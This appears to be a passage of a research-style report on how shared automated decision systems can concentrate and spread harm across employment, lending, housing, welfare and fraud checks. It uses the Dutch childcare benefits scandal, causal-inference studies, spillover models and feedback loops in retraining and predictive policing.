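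If a shared algorithm changes who is out of work, the claim about unrest depends on whether the same people are out of work each time and whether they belong to one group. Using different algorithms offers little protection if they are biased in the same direction. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training, so an older applicant would gain little from employers buying models from different developers.

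### Loans, benefits and fraud flags

Many decisions don't hand out a fixed number of places. The table gives the likely position for the city's main sectors.

| Decision | What usually limits the number | Effect of a shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Vacancies | Changes who goes without, but hardly how many |
| Rented homes | Empty homes | Much the same as for jobs |
| Loans | A minimum score, within the lender's funds | Can change how many go without |
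| Benefits | Legal entitlement | Can change how many go without |
| Fraud checks | A risk score or the number of investigators | Concentrates checks on fewer people |

A bank can usually lend to anyone who meets its standard. So if four banks each refuse 20 percent of applicants, the number of residents who can't borrow from any of them can range from 160 to 20,000, depending on how far the banks' scores agree. Hedden and Raghavan's reply that variety would imply more jobs is not a problem for lending, where variety would in fact mean more loans. More loans aren't always good for borrowers. If one favourable mistake is enough to get a loan, more people who can't repay will borrow, and the banks may respond by raising their standards.

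Benefits are even less like jobs, because a claimant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the money however many others receive it. A wrong refusal therefore doesn't pass the payment to someone else. People also can't take a claim for housing benefit to a competing office, so being rejected by everyone means being refused by several programmes. This is more likely when the programmes share an eligibility assessment.

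Overlap can be more harmful when the number of fraud checks is fixed. Suppose four agencies each investigate 1,000 of the same 100,000 residents a year. If they use the same risk score, the same 1,000 people face four investigations each. If their scores are independent, about 3,940 people face at least one investigation, and almost nobody faces four. The shared score does more damage if four investigations harm a person more than four times as much as one.

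Fixing how many people each sector accepts also doesn't determine how many are rejected by several sectors at once. Suppose the city always has enough jobs, loans, homes and benefit payments for exactly 80 percent of the people who seek them. Algorithms can't change how many people go without each of these, but the number who go without all four can range from zero to 20,000. If the four decisions were independent, it would be about 160. Hedden and Raghavan's objection is therefore strong against the claim that shared hiring software creates unemployment, but much weaker against the claim that related systems could concentrate several kinds of hardship on the same people.

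### Looking across sectors

There is little evidence on that second claim, because none of these studies follows the same people through real decisions about jobs, credit, housing and welfare. The pymetrics records come from a system in real use, but cover only hiring. The language-model studies also concern hiring, and their decisions were simulated. The census experiment comes closest, since it measured mistakes about the same person's work, income and insurance, but its predictions were made for research and nobody lost a job or an insurance policy because of them. Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems, but in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Connor Toups said that the team didn't know where the systems were in use or who was affected.

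A researcher in the city could start with 10,000 adults who had sought all four within two years. If each system independently rejected 20 percent of them, all four would reject about 16 people, and the number would seldom exceed 25 by chance. Finding 60 would be good evidence that the rejections were connected.

The researcher could then estimate how much of the excess reflects ordinary differences between people by recalculating the expected number among residents with similar incomes and qualifications. But if a biased hiring system has already lowered someone's income, adjusting for income will hide part of the system's effect. It would be better to adjust for information from before the first automated decision, and to report the results with and without the adjustment.

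Getting the records may be harder than analysing them. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the data US employment regulators routinely collect are aggregated and anonymised, so nobody can use them to link one applicant's results at different employers. They suggest that agencies ask vendors for access, since a vendor may hold the same person's results from many companies. Even a vendor's records omit people who have stopped applying, so the measured overlap may fall as discouraged residents drop out, even while their situation gets worse. Researchers would also need to survey these people.

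The table should also include the date of each decision and the data used to make it, since a count of rejections doesn't show whether they came from one faulty record or from a chain of harms, each leading to the next.

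## Measuring whether a harm in one sector causes harm in another

Once a researcher has a table of dated decisions, some residents will stand out because they lost a benefit and then a home. To find out whether the first loss caused the second, the researcher needs to know what would have happened to the same people if they had kept the benefit. If A is the loss of the benefit and B is the loss of the home, the spillover from A to B is

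Pr(B if A happens) − Pr(B if A does not happen).

Nobody can observe both probabilities for one person, because each person either keeps the benefit or loses it. Comparing people who lost it with people who didn't is misleading if the two groups already differed.

People who lose benefits tend to be poorer, for example, so landlords might have evicted many of them anyway. Interviews alone would not show which evictions the loss of benefits caused. In the earlier example, all 300 people could truthfully say that a lender and then a landlord had refused them, but the first refusal caused the second for only 50 of them.

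A natural experiment, an event that sorts people into groups almost by chance, can provide the missing comparison. Suppose a court assigns tenants at random to two judges, one who orders eviction in 60 percent of cases and one who does so in 40 percent. The two groups of tenants are alike on average, so later differences between them should come from the judges. If employment a year later is 3 percentage points lower among the stricter judge's tenants, then 20 extra evictions per 100 cases have led to three fewer people in work. Eviction therefore lowers employment among the affected tenants by about 15 percentage points. This estimate applies only to tenants on whom the judges would disagree, and it assumes that the judge affects their employment only through the eviction order.

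When chance doesn't determine who is harmed, researchers can match each harmed person with an unharmed person who looked similar beforehand. They often also compare how the two groups change over time, which removes any fixed difference between them. Matching can still mislead if the groups differ in a way nobody recorded, such as whether a parent could turn to relatives for help.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

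The Dutch childcare benefits scandal looks like a chain of harms that began with biased risk scoring. From 2005, the tax authority paid an allowance to parents who worked or studied and held them responsible for the accuracy of their claims. As politicians demanded tougher action against fraud, the authority began to treat small mistakes as evidence of dishonesty. It wrongly accused thousands of parents, stopped their allowances and demanded repayment of money they had already spent on childcare.

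The authority used a risk-classification model to help detect fraud. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a Statistics Netherlands (CBS) study of child protection among the affected families, describes two of the model's indicators. Low incomes raised the risk score, and from January 2014 until early 2019 the score also depended on whether someone in the household was at least six months behind on health insurance premiums. Debt in one sector could therefore bring a parent under suspicion of fraud in another. The authority also used risk profiles that included nationality, and the government later acknowledged institutional racism at the authority.

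The score affected which parents the authority suspected, but the authority's recovery rules determined how much a suspicion harmed them. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) examined three of these rules. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent could lose the allowance for the whole year over a missing signature or a partly unpaid contribution. A parent who had received 9,000 euros and underpaid her own share by 300 could therefore have to repay all 9,000. Under the "80/20" approach, officials acted against whole groups and accepted that some of the parents were law-abiding. If officials decided that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, the parent couldn't arrange a payment plan. The law had no hardship clause, and the courts upheld the harsh reading of it until October 2019.

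Under the same rules, unbiased scoring would have ruined a different set of parents. Using the scandal as evidence about biased algorithms therefore requires separating the effects of the biased scoring from the effects of the rules.

CBS compared 4,100 affected parents with about 1.26 million other people who had received the allowance. The figures for the affected parents are from the year before the authority first wrongly corrected their allowance, and those for the others are from the equivalent year.

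| Characteristic | Affected parents | Other recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the Netherlands to two Dutch-born parents | 29% | 78% |
| Single-parent household | 48% | 14% |
| Among the poorest fifth of households | 44% | 11% |
| Household debts larger than its assets | 73% | 39% |
| Someone at least six months behind on health insurance | 26% | 2% |

Most of these families had almost no buffer when the demand arrived. After CBS allowed for origin, income and two other characteristics, the odds of being affected were still nearly four times as high for households with the arrears in the last row. The insurance indicator can explain at most part of this association, because more than a third of the 4,100 parents got into trouble in 2012 or 2013, before the indicator entered the model.

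### Debts, lost homes and children in care

The fullest account of what followed is *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), by the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, which the government set up under Mariëtte Hamer. The commission formally interviewed 35 children and 64 parents and studied case files. Parents who couldn't pay the tax authority delayed other bills or took out expensive loans, and then owed fines and collection costs too. Creditors seized part of their wages, and some families lost their electricity. The fraud label kept many parents out of debt-relief programmes for years.

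Most of the parents in the study lost a job or a place on a course, partly because they could no longer pay for childcare. Some were too afraid of another repayment demand to apply for the allowance again. Employers dismissed some parents who worked in finance for being in debt. Many families moved to smaller homes, and some people slept in their cars. One parent became homeless after the authority withheld all her allowances, including her rent allowance. In the terms of the cascade models, a childcare debt caused a housing failure because the authority took the repayment from another benefit.

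Friends and relatives helped with food, childcare and places to stay, but more than half of the parents lost close relationships during the crisis. The harm therefore also reduced the support that could have limited it. Poverty could also make it harder for a child in care to return home. Some parents couldn't afford to visit, and youth protection agencies and judges sometimes took their absence as a lack of interest.

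CBS counted 2,090 children of affected parents whom the authorities placed in care between January 2015 and June 2022, or 3.1 percent of those parents' children. The justice ministry's records list 3,532 children whose removal a judge authorised, but don't show whether the removal came before or after the benefit problems. Neither count includes placements parents agreed to, sometimes under pressure. EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of nearly 5,000 children.

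Newspaper and television investigations from late 2018 led to official inquiries, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Neither the resignation nor the number of children in care shows how many children were removed from their families because of the demands for repayment.

### What the matched study found

The commission concluded that the scandal had played a large role in the removals, and that many would probably not have happened if someone had stabilised the families' situation earlier. CBS had reached a very different result in November 2022, when it studied child-protection measures, in which a court either places a family under supervision or transfers parental authority to a guardian. CBS could not test removals separately with the data it had.

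CBS used ten characteristics, including income, education, household type and use of mental health care, to estimate each affected parent's probability of being affected. It then matched each parent with the unaffected recipient who had the closest probability among people of the same origin, with the same number of children, in the same year. The resulting two groups of 4,100 did not differ significantly in any of the characteristics CBS used.

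| Households with a child-protection measure | Year before | At any time in the three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Matched, unaffected | 2.7% | 4.0% |

Both groups should show some rise, since the second column covers three years and the first only one. The share rose by 1.4 percentage points among affected families and 1.3 among the matched ones, so the estimated effect is 0.1 points. Among all other recipients, only about 1 percent had a measure in the three years. Comparing the affected families with them would have shown a gap of 3 points, and an investigator might have blamed the scandal for all of it.

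The CBS estimate is too imprecise to support CBS's statement that being affected does not raise the chance of a child-protection measure. Its standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.1 points to a rise of about 1.3, which is about a third of the 4 percent who had a measure. Among the roughly 25,000 parents whom the authorities had recognised by July 2022, a rise of one point would mean about 250 more families. All 64 parents who spoke to the commission could therefore be right about their own cases even though the study detected no effect.

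An average can also hide harm that occurs only above a certain level of debt. CBS didn't know how much each family had to repay, and a demand for 1,500 euros may do little lasting harm, while one for 50,000 would ruin a household. If only a tenth of the families owed ruinous sums, and their risk rose by 8 percentage points, the average would rise by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. CBS looked for larger effects among low-income families, single parents and people with a migration background and found none, but belonging to one of these groups is a poor indicator of how much a family owed. The comparison group may also have included some families who came forward as victims after July 2022, which would make the effect look smaller.

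The list of victims also has problems. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), officials had recognised these parents as victims because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their allowances without first sending a letter. According to the authority's records, many did get a letter and had a chance to respond. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not give a well-founded number without reassessing every file. It will not ask for the money back, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

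If CBS's affected group includes such parents, its estimate may understate what happened to the real victims. It is unclear how many it includes, since CBS used only parents whose files officials had fully reviewed. The mistake matters less for measuring spillover than for compensation, because a parent whose allowance the authority stopped after proper notice still has to pay for childcare and rent, whether or not the authority was right.

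Better evidence may not come soon. Replying to questions in the Dutch lower house, a junior minister explained that CBS had abandoned a feasibility study on the affected children in October 2025 because it couldn't make a good before-and-after comparison (*Vragen van het lid Jimmy Dijk (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2025). EenVandaag reported in December 2026 that the government was considering a pilot re-examination of only a few removal files. Since 2022, the University of Groningen has had a plan for reviewing them.

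### From credit to work

Other countries provide cleaner tests of single links. In the hypothetical city, a worker's missed loan payment lowered her credit score, and a forecaster might assume that a low score also makes it harder to find a job. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the United States. American credit reports stop showing a bankruptcy after seven years if the person used Chapter 13 of the bankruptcy code, which involves a repayment plan, and after ten if they used Chapter 7, which usually cancels debts more quickly. The study compared how the two groups' outcomes changed around the time the Chapter 13 records disappeared.

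Credit scores rose sharply, and people borrowed more on credit cards and mortgages. But employment and earnings didn't change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out any sizeable effect. Dobbie and colleagues' explanation is that lenders rely mainly on credit reports, whereas employers have many other ways to judge an applicant.

The American result may not hold everywhere. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) studied Swedish borrowers who had defaulted, and found that one more year with the default on record reduced their employment by about 3 percentage points. The American study also measured what happens when an old record disappears, and by then many people may have settled into jobs where nobody checks credit records. A modeller linking credit to employment therefore needs local evidence, and should include zero among the plausible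 values for the effect.

### Eviction and detention

The evidence that losing a home causes further harm is stronger. *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries, Mader and colleagues, 2024) linked housing-court cases in New York City and in Cook County, which includes Chicago, to records of earnings, hospital visits, homelessness and credit. It found that tenants' earnings and employment were falling, and their hospital visits rising, before they reached court. A simple comparison of evicted tenants with everyone else would have counted this earlier decline as an effect of eviction.

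Because the courts assigned cases to judges at random, the researchers could use differences in how strict the judges were to estimate the effects of an eviction order. They found that an order increased homelessness and hospital visits over the next two years and reduced earnings and access to credit. In the longer run, it left tenants with more debt and lower credit scores. The effects on housing and work were mainly among women and Black tenants, so eviction orders could widen the gap between groups even if judges treated every tenant alike. If the next landlord screens applicants by credit score, the lower score can make it harder to rent another home, which brings the harm back to the housing sector.

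*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang 2018) used bail judges in the same way to study defendants in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County. Defendants released before trial were about 14 percentage points less likely to be convicted than similar defendants who stayed in jail, mostly because fewer of them pleaded guilty. Three to four years later, they were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a job in the formal economy. Detention also reduced the share of people who received work-related benefits, so a single court decision affected both employment and welfare.

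People made the decisions in these studies, but the later effects may not depend much on who or what decided. An evicted tenant has the same difficulty getting to work whether the decision came from a judge, a clerk or a program. The estimates may not apply to the people an AI system harms, however, because they cover only tenants and defendants about whom judges disagree. A screening system could harm people whose cases no judge would have found difficult.

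### Avoiding institutions that keep records

A harm can also spread because people withdraw from institutions. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), the sociologist Sarah Brayne used two large American surveys to show that people who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were less likely than others to deal with hospitals, banks, employers and schools. She uses the term "system avoidance" for this tendency to avoid institutions that keep formal records.

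People who had met the police were more likely to stay away from banks, but no less likely to take part in civic or religious groups, which keep fewer formal records. If poverty or poor health had led them both to meet the police and to withdraw from public life, their participation in those groups should have been lower too. The comparison makes Brayne's explanation more credible, although it can't rule out every other difference between people who had and hadn't met the police, as a natural experiment might.

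The parents who were too frightened to apply for another childcare allowance behaved similarly. The children whom the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen interviewed had also lost trust in youth services, and the commission expects some of them to avoid seeking help when they become parents. Like discouraged job applicants, people who avoid institutions drop out of the records, so administrative data will understate this kind of spillover.

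### Discrimination as a system

Studies of single links can miss their combined effect, as Barbara Reskin (2012) argued in *The Race Discrimination System*. She describes racial disparities in housing, schooling, work, health, credit and justice as parts of one system, because each affects the others. A family that can live only in a poor district may have worse schools, which leads to worse jobs and less money to move. In Reskin's account, the disparities also shape how people perceive race, and those perceptions affect decisions in every sector. She calls this overall effect "über discrimination".

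The theory explains why a reform in one sector can achieve less than expected. If a city makes hiring fair but leaves housing and schooling unchanged, the disadvantage from housing and schooling will keep appearing in applicants' qualifications. Reskin therefore suggests acting on several sectors at once, finding the points where a change has the widest effects, or isolating one sector from the others. Withholding credit scores from landlords would be an example of isolation.

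Reskin's account identifies which links to look for, but not how strong they are. A system can have links in every direction and still absorb most shocks if the links are weak. The American finding on bankruptcy records is a warning against assuming that a link is strong, because the link from credit to work turned out to be close to zero even though it seems obvious.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

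In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) made part of this idea measurable. They distinguish unequal treatment by the current decision-maker from unequal treatment that earlier decisions have built into an applicant's file. Total discrimination is the difference in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups. Direct discrimination is the difference in treatment between members of the two groups whose files are otherwise identical. Systemic discrimination is total discrimination minus direct discrimination.

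Suppose workers from a city's majority and minority are equally able, but 90 percent of the majority and only 60 percent of the minority have a clean credit record. An employer interviews half of the applicants with clean records and a fifth of the rest, whatever group they belong to. The interview rates are then

majority: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%

minority: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%.

The 9-point gap is entirely systemic because the employer treats identical files the same way. If the employer's interview rate were also 5 points lower for minority applicants at each level of credit record, the total gap would be 14 points, 5 of them direct.

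An experiment that sends employers matched fictitious applications would detect the 5 points but miss the other 9, because the researchers make the applications otherwise identical. Bohren and colleagues point out that such experiments can't detect systemic discrimination. An audit that removes group membership from a hiring algorithm and finds no change in its scores would miss it too.

The method requires a measure of qualification, and the choice of measure can change the result. If researchers measure ability after years of unequal schooling, they will treat part of the damage from that schooling as a real difference between workers, whereas if they measure potential in early childhood, they will count the same damage as systemic. Both choices are valid, but they answer different questions, so researchers who report a percentage for systemic discrimination have to explain which measure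 they used.

A systemic gap also doesn't measure how much harm bias in one sector causes in another. In the example, the lender's bias may account for only some of the difference in credit records. If fair lending would raise the minority's share of clean records from 60 to 80 percent, it would raise their interview rate by 0.2 × 30, or 6 points. The other 3 points would come from something else. If employers ignored credit records, as the American bankruptcy study suggests many nearly do, fair lending would add nothing to the interview rate, however biased the lender had been.

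### Strong, weak and unmeasured links

For the city, a modeller could start from these judgements.

| Link | Best evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Bad credit record to less borrowing | Removal of bankruptcy records, United States | Strong |
| Eviction to homelessness, lower earnings and worse health | Random assignment of judges, two US urban areas | Strong |
| Detention to conviction and less work | Random assignment of judges, two US areas | Strong |
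| Bad credit record to unemployment | Near zero in the United States, about 3 points in Sweden | Weak or local |
| Benefit debt to child-protection measures | Matched families, Netherlands | No average effect found; a moderate one is possible |
| Police or court contact to avoiding institutions | US surveys | Plausible, but the cause is less certain |
| Rejection by hiring software to debt or eviction | No direct estimate in these studies | Unmeasured |

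The strong links mostly begin after something severe has happened, such as a court order or a period in jail. Automated decisions tend to come earlier and do less immediate harm, as when a system ranks an applicant low or flags a claim for checking. The beginning of the city's chain is therefore its least certain part. Even in the Netherlands, according to another government answer to the Tweede Kamer, nobody has specifically studied how often demands to repay allowances go to people who also receive social security benefits.

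Scoring systems make one kind of natural experiment easy. Suppose the city's benefits office suspends payments for every claimant with a risk score of 700 or more. People with scores of 699 and 701 are nearly identical, but only those with 701 lose their payments. If landlords evict 80 of the 1,000 claimants just above the cutoff within a year and 50 of the 1,000 just below it, the suspensions cause about three evictions per 100 people. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

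The researcher would need the scores, the eviction records and a way to link them, and would have to check that no other programme uses the same cut-off. The result would apply only to people near the cut-off. People with much higher scores may have less money saved and fewer relatives to turn to, so they would need a separate comparison.

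## Calculating whether the harm dies out or grows

A measured spillover covers only one step, from one harm to the next. Some people who lose a job then lose their home, some of those lose their benefits, which causes a few of them to miss a chance of work. To find the total harm, a modeller adds up all these rounds. If each round is smaller than the one before, the harm dies out and the total is finite. If the rounds don't shrink, the total keeps growing until something outside the calculation stops it. Similarly, a bank failure spreads only if each failed bank causes more than one creditor to fail on average.

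### Adding up the spillovers

Let one point of harm in a sector mean that 1 percent of residents suffer a failure there within a year, such as losing their home. Direct harm is what the automated decisions cause by themselves. The total is the direct harm plus the spillovers from other sectors:

h = s + Ch.

Here h lists the total harm in each sector, s lists the direct harm, and C is a table of spillovers. If losing a job raises the chance of eviction by 10 percentage points, the entry in C from hiring to housing is 0.1. Multiplying s by C gives the first round of spillovers, and each further multiplication gives the next round. After a few rounds the mix of harms usually settles, and each round is then a fixed multiple of the one before. This multiple is the largest eigenvalue of C, and the total harm is finite if the eigenvalue is below 1.

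In the hypothetical city, suppose automated decisions directly cause 5 points of harm in each of the four sectors, and each point causes c points in each of the other three. Every round is then 3c times the size of the one before, and the total in each sector is

5 / (1 − 3c).

The total is 7.1 points at c = 0.1 and 50 points at c = 0.3. If c is 1/3 or more, the total grows without limit. With n sectors, the total is finite only if the spillover c is below 1/(n − 1), so a spillover of 0.3 gives a finite total with four sectors but not with five.

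Real spillovers differ between pairs of sectors, and harm can keep growing only if it returns to where it started. If harm ran only one way, from hiring to credit to housing to welfare, 5 points in hiring would add up to only 17 across the four sectors, even if nine in ten harms led to the next. If harm in welfare also led back to hiring, the eigenvalue would be the fourth root of the product of the four spillovers. With a return spillover of 0.05 and the other three still at 0.9, the eigenvalue is 0.44, well below the limit of 1, so one weak link can keep harm in a loop from growing. Short loops, such as the one between eviction and credit scores, deserve more attention.

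The eigenvalue stays the same if a modeller changes the unit of harm in one sector, because the conversion cancels out around any loop. A modeller can therefore test whether harm grows without deciding how many refused loans equal a month without home care, but still has to decide this to add the harms from different sectors into one total.

### Why harm levels off, and when it jumps

The linear model can count the same loss many times, but someone who has lost her home can't lose it again the next week. The number of people spillovers can reach is also limited. If the systems make their mistakes independently and each directly harms 5 percent of residents, 18.5 percent suffer at least one direct harm. As long as one person's harm doesn't affect anyone else, spillovers can reach only these people, so no sector's total can exceed 18.5 points.

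| Spillover c | Total per sector, linear model | Total per sector, if harm stays with the person and happens once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 11.0 |
| 1/3 | No finite total | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | No finite total | 15.2 |

The last column shows no special change at one third. An eigenvalue above 1 is therefore a warning of wider growth only if harm also passes between people. This can happen when relatives spend their savings on someone who has lost a job, or when a system learns from one person's record to refuse similar people.

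The linear model also can't show a sudden jump, because doubling the direct harm always doubles the total. A jump needs thresholds, as it does among banks. Suppose every 100 residents in trouble push another 30 into trouble, mostly relatives who help them. Once a fifth of the city is in trouble, the helpers run out of money, and every 100 push in another 90. If the direct harm affects 13.9 percent of residents, the total is 13.9/0.7, or 19.9 percent. If it affects 14.1 percent, the total passes 20 percent, the spillovers triple, and the harm spreads to nearly everyone. A linear model fitted to data from before the jump would have forecast 20.1 percent. Bringing the direct harm back down to 13.9 percent wouldn't undo the damage. In this example, it would have to fall below 2 percent.

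### Bias as compound interest

So far the direct harm has stayed the same from year to year. It may not, because the operators retrain their systems on data that earlier decisions have shaped. The toy formula by Bohdal and colleagues describes this growth over time:

risk ~ β^t,

where t is the time since the first systems went into use and β is the rate at which models amplify bias. (It has nothing to do with the β in the bank models.) They think β is typically above 1. If t counts rounds of retraining, ten rounds multiply the bias by 1.6 at a rate of 1.05 and by 6.2 at a rate of 1.2. At 0.95, they reduce it to 0.6 of its original size.

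*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes a similar claim without the formula. It argues that people who work with AI adopt its biases, that their decisions become part of the next model's training data, and that each new model is more distorted than the last.

Bias amplified in one round may not grow at the same rate in the next. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, trained a model to label photographs of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70 percent of the human labels were female. The first model's labels were 90 percent female, 1.29 times the human share. Another round at that rate would give an impossible 116 percent. Later models learned from a mixture of human labels and earlier models' labels, and the female share rose to 97 percent over 16 rounds, with most of the increase in the first round.

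The formula also implies that a system that starts out unbiased never becomes biased. But according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Mishler and Dalmasso found that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once people respond to it.

### When amplification has a ceiling

Taori and Hashimoto also worked out when repeated training can't amplify bias beyond a certain amount. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. If no model's bias exceeds that of its training data by more than δ, the total amplification is at most

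δ × (m + k) / m,

however many rounds follow. Suppose δ is 2 percentage points. The ceiling is 4 points if the model labels half of the new examples and 10 if it labels four fifths. If people label nothing, there is no ceiling.

The result holds only if people keep labelling new examples as they did before the first model existed, and if δ does not rise as the dataset grows. Recruiters who have picked up a hiring system's preferences no longer meet the first condition, even if they make every decision themselves.

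Whether δ is small depends on how the model handles ambiguous cases. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always picks the more likely answer labels all of them nurses, while one that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time keeps the original proportion. Screening software with a fixed cut-off behaves more like the first model, because it gives the same answer in every similar case.

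In an experiment where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of dog labels in the model's output rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, although the model supplied four fifths of the new labels. But the ceiling is hard to estimate in advance. When language models wrote text by searching for the most likely wording, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds, above the ceiling that Taori and Hashimoto had calculated from the first model's error.

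### Five rounds of retraining

A recent experiment makes it possible to check the growth rate round by round. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies that its previous version had written. After each round, they had the model identify people's occupations from real biographies and measured how much its success differed between men and women. The model wrote the training biographies either by continuing the opening words of real ones or by imitating three examples.

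| Round | Bias score, continuing real openings | Bias score, imitating examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

With real openings, the rate per round ranged from 0.95 to 1.28 and averaged 1.08. With imitation, bias grew for two rounds and then fell almost to its starting level, so the rate averaged 1.004. A forecaster who extended these averages to ten rounds would expect bias to grow by a factor of 2.2 with real openings and hardly at all with imitation.

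The rate also depends on the measure. For the models trained with real openings, the score on one test of gender stereotypes doubled over the five rounds, but on another the share of stereotyped choices fell from 57.8 to 55.6 percent. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic text consistently amplifies bias. Their main score supports this in that it never returned to its starting level, but it doesn't support a constant rate. They tested one small model, and only for gender bias in English biographies.

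Real data don't always prevent bias from growing. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) mixed equal amounts of unbiased real data and biased synthetic data in every round, and the gap between the salaries the model recommended for men and women still widened. This is consistent with a ceiling like Taori and Hashimoto's, which limits growth but doesn't rule it out.

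### Estimating the feedback from two updates

A more realistic alternative to a constant rate comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Hardt assumes that one part of an outcome has nothing to do with the model, such as the quality of a video, while another part follows from the model's own prediction, because a platform promotes the videos it expects people to watch. In the simplest case,

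next prediction = signal + b × current prediction,

where b is the strength of the feedback. This has the same form as h = s + Ch, with rounds of training in place of rounds of spillovers. If b is between −1 and 1, the prediction settles at signal / (1 − b).

Suppose a fraud model gives one district a risk score of 10, then 13 after the first retraining and 14.5 after the second. The second increase is half the first, so b is 0.5 and the score will settle at 16. A forecaster who assumed that every retraining would multiply the score by 1.3, as the first did, would expect a score of 138 after ten retrainings.

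Hardt proves that two updates are enough to find b, but only if the signal and the feedback stay the same. If fraud itself rises between updates, the calculation will wrongly count the rise as feedback.

A score can also settle at an unfair level. Suppose two districts have the same signal of 4, but inspectors react more strongly to the score in one, so b is 0.8 there and 0.5 in the other. The score settles at 20 in the first district and 8 in the second. A regulator who checked only whether the scores had stopped growing would miss the difference.

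### Decisions that create their own records

Police patrols and fraud checks produce the data that later guide them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled one officer and two areas. Each day the officer picks an area at random, with probability equal to its share of recorded crime. Only crime the officer finds goes into the record. If both areas have the same crime rate, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the earliest records. One area may permanently get far more policing than the other, but the gap doesn't keep growing.

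If the officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. In this model, the larger record grows roughly as the smaller one raised to the power 1.1. If each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, the second gets nine tenths of the patrols only after the officer has recorded about 3.5 trillion crimes. The patrols shift faster when the areas differ more and the system discards old records. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, in which 1 percent of records disappeared each day, the patrols converged on the area with more crime within 1,000 days, although its crime rate justified only 57 percent of them.

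Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the record no matter where officers go. In the 10 and 11 percent example, giving reports half the weight lowers the second area's long-run share from 100 percent to 53.6 percent, close to the 52.4 percent its crime rate justifies. The calculation assumes that reports reflect the true amount of crime, but Ensign and colleagues warn that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

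Even the direction of the bias can vary from city to city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol, a predictive-policing method, with hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. Both had feedback loops, and in some settings the loops sent more officers to White neighbourhoods. PredPol was fairer on average, but the researchers concluded that its bias grew faster, so it might do worse later. In five of the eight settings, however, the racial gap in police numbers changed fastest under hot-spot policing that used only the past month's records. A modeller who calculates group harm may therefore have to include a feedback loop in the alternative to the AI system as well.

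Lenders have a related problem, because they can learn whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which everyone would repay but the lender accepts only a tenth of applicants. All of those accepted repay, so retraining makes the model as confident as possible in its selections. The model ends up as far as possible from the one that complete records would produce, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. The other nine tenths stay excluded, so the mistake lasts without spreading to anyone new.

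With complete records, a model that is repeatedly retrained is certain to settle if the population responds weakly enough to each change in it. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender with incomplete records can stay within a known distance of that result by assuming the worst about rejected applicants that is consistent with what it knows about them. In their lending simulation, this worked almost as well as having every applicant's repayment record.

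### The welfare scenario

The welfare scenario by Darius and colleagues, of the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, combines several of these loops. In the full version, AI agents also apply for benefits on citizens' behalf. The agencies' agents learn from one another which signs to treat as suspicious, and each agency takes their agreement as confirmation. Extra checks on people with a high-risk label turn up more irregularities, which seems to justify the label. Some people move house to avoid attention, and the systems may treat the move as another sign of risk. People who depend on public programmes can't keep their agents' data separate, as wealthier citizens can.

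This is a scenario, not evidence that harm grows. It includes no spillover or feedback rates, so nobody can calculate from it whether the harm would grow or settle. It is more useful as a guide to what to measure.

For example, suppose 5 percent of claims are fraudulent in each of two districts, and an agency checks 900 claims in one and 100 in the other. It finds 45 cases in the first and 5 in the second. A model that learns from the number of cases will rate the first district nine times as risky and send even more inspectors there. A model that learns from cases per check will rate the two districts equally. The scenario's loop of growing suspicion therefore depends partly on which measure the agency uses, which an outsider could look up.

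### Testing the calculation

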